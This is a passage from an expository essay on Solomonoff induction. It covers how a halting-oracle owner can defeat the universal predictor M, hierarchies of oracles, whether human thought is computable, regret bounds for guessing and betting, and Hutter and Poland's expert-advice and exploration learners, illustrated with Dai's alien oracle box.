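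The owner could also use Putnam's construction against the inductor. M's probabilities for the two possible next bits always add to less than one, so at least one of them is below one half, and the box can identify such a bit after finitely many questions. If the owner chooses that bit every time, the inductor loses more than one bit in every round. The resulting sequence is noncomputable but, like the halting table and the digits of Omega, limit-computable.

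On this sequence, M never gives the observed string a higher probability than a fair coin does. This makes the sequence Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, even though a fixed rule determines every bit. M also dominates every computable forecaster and every universal mixture based on another reference machine, which means that M's probability for any string is at least a constant fraction of theirs, with a constant that depends on the forecaster. So on this sequence, none of them can exceed the fair coin's probability by more than a constant factor.

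This sequence is defined in terms of M, which could make it seem contrived, but the inductor does almost as badly on Omega, whose definition does not refer to M.

### Who could run M

M would be a universal method if the people who could run it had no better forecaster. In a computable world, people can build only computable forecasters, so they can't run M. In a world with a halting oracle, they can run M, but also forecasters that predict Omega or the defeating sequence without error. M falls behind those forecasters by about one bit per observation, forever.

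The second half of the dilemma doesn't require a full halting oracle. Anyone who can compute M's forecasts can work out a sequence that defeats them, and can therefore forecast that sequence perfectly.

People with a halting oracle could enlarge the mixture to include every hypothesis that uses the oracle. That would restore the regret bound, but they could not run the new mixture. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* proves this for the first level by showing that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates every limit-computable distribution. The proof is the ordinary diagonal argument, with every program allowed to consult the halting oracle. The same argument works at every finite level. The table numbers the oracles in the same way as Dai's boxes.

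| Strongest oracle people have | Mixture that matches every forecaster they can build | Oracle that would let them run it |
|---|---|---|
| None | M | Level 1 |
| Level 1 | M with level-1 hypotheses added | Level 2 |
| Level 2 | M with level-2 hypotheses added | Level 3 |

This regress does not show that oracles are impossible. Ord points out in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that a contradiction arises only when a type of machine can carry out the diagonal construction against itself. A more powerful type of machine can carry it out against a weaker one without contradiction, as the owner of the box does with M.

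There is a similar trade-off between how much a language can express and whether a machine can compute probabilities for its sentences. Putnam wanted inductive logic to have both a language that could express all of empirical science and probabilities that a machine could use. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines what happens when the language includes arithmetic. In Gaifman and Snir's 1982 framework, every truth of arithmetic gets probability one. An arithmetical formula that defined these probabilities would therefore also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. It follows that no machine could compute them, even with an oracle from any finite level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

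Gaifman and Snir solved this by requiring a definition only for the probabilities of simple statements about observations, since these determine all the rest. Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for having arithmetic in the language. They propose instead that the probabilities respect what the axioms can prove. Some such probabilities are definable in arithmetic, but even these are not computable. A forecaster who wants to reason explicitly about hypotheses like Dai's oracle therefore faces the same difficulty as one who wants to run M.

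### Giving M the oracle's answers

A defender of M can object that the comparison with the box's owner is unfair, because the owner has read answers that the inductor never saw. If the answers appear in the stream before the bits they help to predict, the inductor can use them too. The results on partly regular streams guarantee that its normalized forecasts will learn any total computable rule that connects the answers to later bits.

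This reply works for Omega. If the box announces each digit just before the source prints it, the inductor learns to copy the digits, as it does with the two Omega devices. The inductor still loses about a bit on each announcement, but the owner of the box doesn't have to forecast the announcements, so it is fair to score only the source's digits.

The stream has to contain the answers the owner uses. If the owner asks the box a thousand questions in private and publishes only another source's forecasts, the inductor sees none of the answers. If the published forecasts also enter the stream and are always certain and correct, the inductor learns to copy them, because copying is a total computable rule. If they are instead probabilities such as 0.9, convergence is unproved, as it was for the Omega device that sometimes reversed a digit.

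The reply fails completely against a source that reacts to the inductor. Suppose that in each round the box answers one question from a fixed list, and the answer is added to the inductor's data. The source, which has its own box, then prints a bit to which the inductor gives a probability below one half. The inductor loses more than one bit on every such round, while a rival with a box can predict the source perfectly. Adding the rival's private answers to the stream would not help, because they would change the inductor's forecast, and the source would choose its bit against the new forecast.

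The dispute is partly about whether the box is a source of evidence or part of the forecasting method. If it supplies a few answers and then stops answering, it is natural to treat those answers as evidence and give them to the inductor. If people can consult the box at any stage of any calculation, as they now use a computer, it is part of their method, and M without an oracle is too weak a standard for judging them.

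### No universal method

Sterkenburg concludes that no universal method of prediction can exist. A defender could reply that M is the best compromise between Putnam's requirements, since it learns every computable pattern and a program can at least approximate it. Sterkenburg answers that one could equally say M meets neither requirement. Its forecasts are not computable, and it competes with the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which are an unnatural choice for the class of methods people could use.

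The conclusion is correct if a method has to be something its users can carry out, but M can still serve as a standard for judging forecasts. Solomonoff had something like this in mind when he called M a "gold standard" for practical systems. The usual way to approximate M is to limit the running time of the programs in the mixture and raise the limit as more computing power becomes available.

Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate M is nearly empty. For any computable forecaster, we could design a universal machine that runs only that forecaster within the chosen limits and simulates other programs only beyond them. The forecaster would then count as an approximation of M. Laplace's rule would qualify, and so would a rule that expects every run of ones to end tomorrow. Without an argument for a particular machine and particular limits, we can't use the advice to choose among these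 forecasters.

Neth uses this difficulty to argue that defenders of M cannot combine their answers to two objections, a dilemma Sterkenburg also reports. They answer the objection that M depends on the choice of machine by saying that all versions of M eventually agree if the data come from a computable law. They answer the objection that nobody can compute M by recommending computable approximations. But the approximations need not converge on each other, so the first answer does not cover them. By Putnam's argument, each approximation has a computable sequence that it can never learn but another may.

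For example, suppose one approximation behaves like Laplace's rule, while another gives some starting weight to the hypothesis of alternating bits. If the data are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the Laplace-like approximation stays near one half while the other approaches certainty about each next bit, so their predictions never converge. We could accept only approximations that can learn exactly the same sequences, but then they would all miss some of the same computable patterns.

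If everything a person says and does is computable, a computable set of probabilities accounts for it as well as M does. It is therefore hard to see what could make M the person's real probabilities and the approximations only aids to calculation, as a defender of M might insist.

### Whether human thought is computable

The claim that only computable forecasters matter also assumes that people are computable. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has denied this since the late 1980s. His argument is based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but it also has a version for the halting problem. Suppose a program A captured everything mathematicians can do to recognise that programs never stop, and never made a mistake. We could then write a program C that runs A on C itself, stops if A outputs that C never stops, and otherwise runs for ever. If A gave that output, C would stop and A would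 be wrong. So A never gives it, and C runs for ever. We have just worked out that C never stops, which A cannot do, so A does not capture everything mathematicians can do.

The weak step is the assumption that A never makes a mistake. We can conclude that C never stops only if we know that A is reliable, and we don't know this about a program complex enough to describe us. We have proved only that if A is reliable, C never stops, and a program can prove that too. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so the program that describes them might output something false.

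Penrose infers that the brain must exploit some noncomputable physical process, which he looks for in a future theory of quantum gravity. In a 2013 essay, Aaronson rejects both Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem and his noncomputable physics. He treats the supposed power to see that a system of axioms is consistent as a private experience, which outsiders can't test, just as they can't test whether a robot really enjoys its food. He considers instead whether people might be unpredictable, even if all physical laws are computable, because their choices depend on quantum states left over from the early universe. Nobody could measure these states in advance without disturbing them, and no known law gives their probabilities.

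Being unpredictable does not make someone a better forecaster. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin before each forecast and, depending on the toss, gives a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2 that the next bit is 1. The expected loss is about 1.32 bits, whatever the bit is. A computable forecaster that averages the two probabilities always assigns one half and has a loss of exactly 1 bit. In general, averaging over random choices never increases the expected log loss, and M's loss stays within a constant of the averaged forecaster's. Aaronson's quantum states have no known probabilities to average over, but they too would help only if they were connected with the bits being forecast.

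If Penrose is right, the regret bound covers too small a class of forecasters to guarantee that M does nearly as well as people. But people would do better than M only if they had a noncomputable ability that helped them predict the source in question. A person who could answer every halting question would save about a bit per digit on Omega, but very little on the halting table. Even if Penrose's argument were sound, it would establish much less than the ability to answer every halting question, because it concerns only programs like C, which are built to defeat a particular program.

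We cannot tell from human forecasting records whether people have such an ability, because a person makes only finitely many forecasts and a program can reproduce them all from a stored table. The regret bound applies to that program, but it may be very weak. If someone correctly announced a thousand new digits of Omega, a program that reproduced them would need about a thousand bits, less a constant, so the inductor could lose a bit on every digit without violating the bound. Luck would hardly be a plausible explanation for the person's success, but we would also have to ask whether they had seen a list of the digits, like the sheet that the aliens sold.

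## From probabilities to guesses and choices

The regret bound keeps the inductor's log loss close to that of every computable forecaster, even on a noncomputable sequence. But people often have to make a single guess or choose an action, and a forecaster with a low log loss can still guess badly.

### Two forecasters

Suppose that at every step forecaster A assigns probability 0.51 to the bit that occurs. Its loss is 0.97 bits per step, barely better than always assigning one half. Yet if we turn its forecasts into guesses by choosing the more probable bit, every guess is right. Forecaster B assigns the correct bit probability 1 at odd steps and 0.49 at even steps. Its average loss is about 0.51 bits per step, but half its guesses are wrong.

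A Bayesian mixture of the two comes to predict almost as B does. If both start with a weight of 1/2, the first step nearly doubles B's weight relative to A's. At the second step, the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of 0.497, so it guesses wrong. B's log loss then grows more slowly than A's, by an average of 0.46 bits per step, and the mixture guesses wrong at every even step. The mixture still satisfies the log-loss guarantee, since its loss is far lower than A's.

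M has some protection against this because it contains other forecasters besides A and B. Adding a few instructions to A's program gives a forecaster that makes the same guesses with certainty and has no loss. If this new program is 100 bits long, M's total loss is at most about 100 bits. Each time M guesses wrong, it has given the correct bit a probability of one half or less, so it loses at least one bit. M therefore guesses wrong at most about 100 times, however long the sequence is.

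This works only because A is never wrong. M's total loss stays bounded only on computable sequences, so on a noncomputable sequence every computable guesser keeps making mistakes. A copy that was always certain would incur an infinite loss at its first mistake.

### A bound on wrong guesses

The copy can hedge instead. Suppose a computable guesser errs on a fraction e of n steps, where e is less than one half. A forecaster that gives each of its guesses a probability of 1 − e has a total loss of

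$$n\Big[e\log_2\frac{1}{e}+(1-e)\log_2\frac{1}{1-e}\Big]=n\,H(e)$$

If the hedged copy has a K-bit program, M's total loss is at most about nH(e) + K bits, where H is the binary entropy function. Each wrong guess again adds at least one bit to M's loss, so M makes at most nH(e) + K wrong guesses, apart from a constant. The copy doesn't need to be given e in advance, because it can estimate e from the guesser's record by Laplace's rule, which adds at most about 20 bits to the loss over a million steps.

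| Guesser's error rate | Limit on M's long-run error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 11% | 50% |
| 20% | 72% |

Once the guesser errs on more than 11% of steps, the bound no longer guarantees that M does better than tossing a coin.

In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford proved the same bound for Bayesian classifiers. They assumed the examples are independent draws from a fixed law, but the argument for M above works on any sequence.

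They also showed that a Bayesian whose hypotheses leave out the true law can do much worse than the best classifier it considers. In one case, the best classifier errs on 20% of examples. Infinitely many bad classifiers are always right on the 30% of examples that are easy and guess at random on the rest, so each errs on 35%. After 1,000 examples, the good classifier has made about 200 errors, and it takes about 722 bits to specify which examples it got wrong. Among the first 2^700 bad classifiers, we can expect one to match all 700 hard examples by luck, and it takes only about 700 bits to specify which one. With suitable starting weights, Bayes' rule gives this lucky classifier more weight than the good one, though it still errs on 35% of new examples. More data will reduce its weight, but by then another bad classifier will have guessed correctly on even more hard examples.

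The source in this example follows a computable law, and M's mixture includes computable laws. M is in the same position as their Bayesian only when the law is noncomputable.

A noncomputable source can make M guess worse than a simple rule does. Suppose a source prints zeros except at every fiftieth step, where it prints the bit that M considers less likely. M guesses wrong at each of those steps. A computable forecaster that assigns one half there and predicts zero elsewhere loses exactly one bit at each special step, so by the regret bound M's probabilities at those steps must approach one half. About half of the special bits must be ones, because otherwise a forecaster that learned their frequency would beat M by a growing margin. Always guessing zero is therefore wrong on about 1% of steps, while M is wrong on 2%. This argument does not settle whether another source could raise M's error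 rate to the 8% that the bound allows.

In 2009 Dai described the extreme case, in which the source always outputs the opposite of M's guess. M is never right, and the lead of the rule "always guess zero" over M grows without limit. That rule is right about half the time, and H(1/2) is 1, so the bound is exact in this case.

M's user could avoid this by guessing at random, choosing each bit with the probability M gives it. Against the source that interferes at every fiftieth step, these guesses would be wrong on only about 1% of steps, provided the source cannot predict the random choices. But random guessing does worse on ordinary data. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, always guessing heads is wrong on 10% of tosses, while guessing heads 90% of the time is wrong on 18%.

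### Combining guessers instead of forecasts

Prediction with expert advice is a better way to combine the same computable guessers. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* (Hutter and Poland, 2005) allows any countable list of guessers, called experts, with any starting weights. At each step, each expert incurs a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one.

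The obvious method, following whichever expert has the lowest total loss so far, can fail badly. Suppose one expert's losses are 0, 1, 0, 1 and the other's are 1/2, 0, 1, 0, with both continuing to alternate between 0 and 1. Each expert loses about half a unit per step on average. But from the second step onwards, the current leader always loses a full unit on the next step, so the follower loses about twice as much as either expert.

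Hutter and Poland's method adds a penalty for complexity to each expert's total loss, subtracts a random amount, and follows the expert with the lowest result. The randomness stops the source from anticipating which expert the method will follow. Its influence declines as losses accumulate. For an expert with starting weight w, let k = ln(1/w). On any sequence of n steps, the method's expected excess loss over that expert is at most about

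$$2\sqrt{2nk}$$

plus smaller terms. This holds even if the source reacts to the method's earlier guesses. The excess grows with the square root of n, so the average excess per step shrinks to zero.

The next table compares the two guarantees for a guesser that has a 100-bit program and is wrong on 1% of steps. It includes the smaller terms in Hutter and Poland's bound but leaves out the constant in M's bound.

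| Steps | Limit on M's error rate | Limit on the expert-advice error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2% | 36% |
| 1 million | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| 1 billion | 8.1% | 1.1% |

M has the better guarantee at first, but its limit never falls to the guesser's own error rate, because M weighs its forecasters by log loss rather than by the errors that matter here.

This weakness disappears when the data come from a computable law. Hutter and Poland quote a bound for Bayesian mixtures in that case. If the best guesser who knows the law makes L errors in expectation, the mixture makes at most L + 2√(Lk) + 2k in expectation, where k now depends on the weight of the law. For a law with a 100-bit program and L equal to 10,000 errors in a million steps, the bound is about 11,800 errors, or 1.2% of steps. A user of M therefore loses a guarantee about guesses when the world is noncomputable, though the log-loss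 guarantee still holds.

### Bets with unequal payoffs

Some bettors need the guarantee that M provides. Suppose a bettor divides all their money between the two possible bits in proportion to their forecast, and the money on the correct bit doubles. Each step multiplies the bettor's wealth by twice the probability they gave to that bit. Someone who starts with £1 and uses M has £2ⁿM(x) after n steps. By dominance, a rival with a 100-bit program never has more than about 2^100 times as much, and the effect of this factor on the average growth rate shrinks as the betting continues.

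After 100 steps, this kind of bettor turns £1 into about £7 using A and about £400 trillion using B. If each right guess earns a fixed prize instead, the bettor earns twice as much using A as using B.

Yudkowsky expected a guarantee about probabilities to carry over to decisions unless a superior adversary was choosing the sequence. Dai replied with a game that needs no adversary. It uses the busy beaver number BB(n), the most steps a Turing machine with n states can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. BB(n) grows faster than any computable function. The sequence consists of BB(1) ones, a zero, BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, a zero, and so on. At each step, a bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) whatever the next bit is, while a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise.

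After the first few runs, a person who knows how the sequence works will always bet on 1, because zeros are too rare to be worth betting on. This strategy takes one line to program. Someone who follows M's probabilities will bet on 0 whenever M gives it a probability above 2^(−100). This happens at steps that are easy to describe from the earlier runs, such as when the current run is exactly twice as long as the last one. The true end of a long run is much harder to describe, so these bets fail, and the person following M keeps falling further behind.

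The person can prove that betting on 1 is better without being able to calculate when a zero will come. Dai took this as evidence that a computable decision-maker can benefit from reasoning about probabilities that no program can compute.

M's bad bets become a vanishing share of all bets, so the example is less damaging than it looks. To avoid this, Dai suggested a second sequence, in which each run ends at the first length that takes more than 100 bits to describe given the earlier runs. But that choice closely tracks which lengths M assigns low probability, which makes the source more like an adversary again. The expert-advice guarantee covers both games, since "always bet on 1" is a computable strategy with bounded payoffs. But with payoffs this small, the guarantee wouldn't imply any profit until after more than 2^200 steps.

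### When actions change the observations

After seeing the next bit, a gambler can work out what every possible bet would have earned. But someone who chooses between actions often learns only the result of the action they took. For example, an agent that never queries an oracle gets no evidence about the oracle's answers.

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, designed a learner for such problems that sometimes tries a strategy at random. At step t it does so with probability t^(−1/4), which is 10% at step 10,000 and about 3% at step one million. Otherwise, it follows the strategy whose estimated record is best after a random adjustment like the one above.

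Actions can also affect later losses. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round. Defecting always gives a player a lower loss in the current round, whatever the other player does. But if the opponent plays "tit for tat", copying the player's previous move, always cooperating is better in the long run. A learner that compares strategies one round at a time will never discover this. Poland and Hutter therefore have the learner follow its chosen strategy for longer and longer periods.

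If every program is included as a strategy, the learner's average loss is eventually no higher than that of any computable strategy. This holds for any problem with bounded losses, even if the environment isn't computable. The learner isn't computable, because it would have to determine which programs will produce an output. Cutting off each program after 2^t operations at step t makes it computable, and the guarantee then covers every strategy that meets the time limit.

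The guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. For a strategy with starting weight w, one term in the bound is proportional to (1/w)^22, which is 2^220 for a 10-bit program. Poland and Hutter remark that a good strategy for a moderately complex task might need 500 bits, and that a weight of 2^(−500) is indistinguishable from zero in practice. Learning is slow because the learner searches so many strategies with so little feedback, and it would be just as slow in a computable world.

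A more basic limitation of their guarantee is that it compares the learner's loss with what other strategies would have lost on the history that actually occurred. In their "heaven and hell" example, an agent can pray or curse at each step. It loses nothing as long as it always prays, but a single curse sends it to hell, where it has the maximum loss at every step for ever. Once the learner has cursed, a strategy that always prays is also evaluated in hell, where it does just as badly. The learner therefore has almost no regret, although it would have lost nothing if it had always prayed.

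No learner can avoid this problem without prior knowledge, since praying might just as well have been the fatal action. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* gives a similar example, in which the agent is safe as long as it keeps repeating its first action, but any sensible learner will soon try the other action and incur a large loss.

Poland and Hutter proved a stronger result for problems in which mistakes are reversible and the environment's next state depends only on its current state and the action taken. If some computable strategy can always reach an ideal course of events within a fixed number of steps, their learner does as well in the long run as if it had never made a mistake. The tit-for-tat opponent satisfies this condition because it cooperates again once the player does.

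Their learner can fail to recover even from a reversible mistake. In a variant of heaven and hell, an agent in hell at step t can return to heaven by praying for t steps in a row. The learner explores too often to pray for that long without interruption, so it almost surely ends up in hell forever. A few lines of code could simulate either version, so noncomputability doesn't cause these difficulties.

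### Whether to buy the box

The guardian in Dai's story forbids people to buy more of the aliens' boxes. But buyers only need to know whether acting on a box's answers will benefit them, not whether the box is an oracle.

Suppose a casino takes even-money bets of £1 on successive digits of Omega, one digit per hour. With the series of questions described earlier, the box can supply the digits at the same rate. If the box is genuine, someone who bets on its answers wins £8,760 a year. Without a box, no computable strategy can expect to do appreciably better than break even in the long run, so the box's value here comes entirely from noncomputability.

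The strategy "ask the next question and bet on the answer" is computable, because a program can write the questions and copy the replies without being able to compute them. The guarantees for computable strategies therefore apply to this strategy, even though the box is not computable.

Anyone can easily test this strategy on the free sample by comparing its answers with the casino's digits before risking money. Suppose the strategy has a 100-bit program, and a learner uses Hutter and Poland's method to choose its bets from the first hour. By their bound, the learner makes at most about 3,250 wrong bets on average in the first year, so its expected profit is at least £2,260. The bound first guarantees an expected profit after about 4,800 hours, or 200 days. People would probably trust the box much sooner, since they wouldn't start by considering every possible program.

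M's user would also eventually bet with the box, because M's normalized forecasts come to reflect that the casino's digits copy the box's answers. So the guardian's refusal does not follow from its prior.

This would be harder to learn if the aliens gave no free sample and only rented out boxes, at 50p an hour. A learner that never rented one would see no answers, so it would have no reason, based on its record, to start. Poland and Hutter's learner is sure to explore eventually, but it delays complex strategies so long that a strategy with a 100-bit program would not be eligible until at least step 2^800. A learner that considered only two strategies, renting and declining, would probably try the box within a few hours. Both learners would face the same choice if the box were an ordinary computer running a secret program.

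The most serious risk is that the aliens are cheating. A box with 10,000 stored digits of Omega would pass more than a year of tests and could then give wrong answers. If every bet is £1, the learner can stop trusting the box after a modest loss. But a learner that stakes all its money each time doubles it with every correct answer and loses everything at the first wrong one. Regret bounds for limited losses don't protect against this, and a learner with no money left can't switch to a more cautious strategy.

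The guardian could therefore have a good reason to limit how much people stake on the boxes or forbid uses in which one wrong answer would be disastrous. That reason would apply equally to a sealed box that contained only a stored list, and it does not require believing that oracles are impossible.
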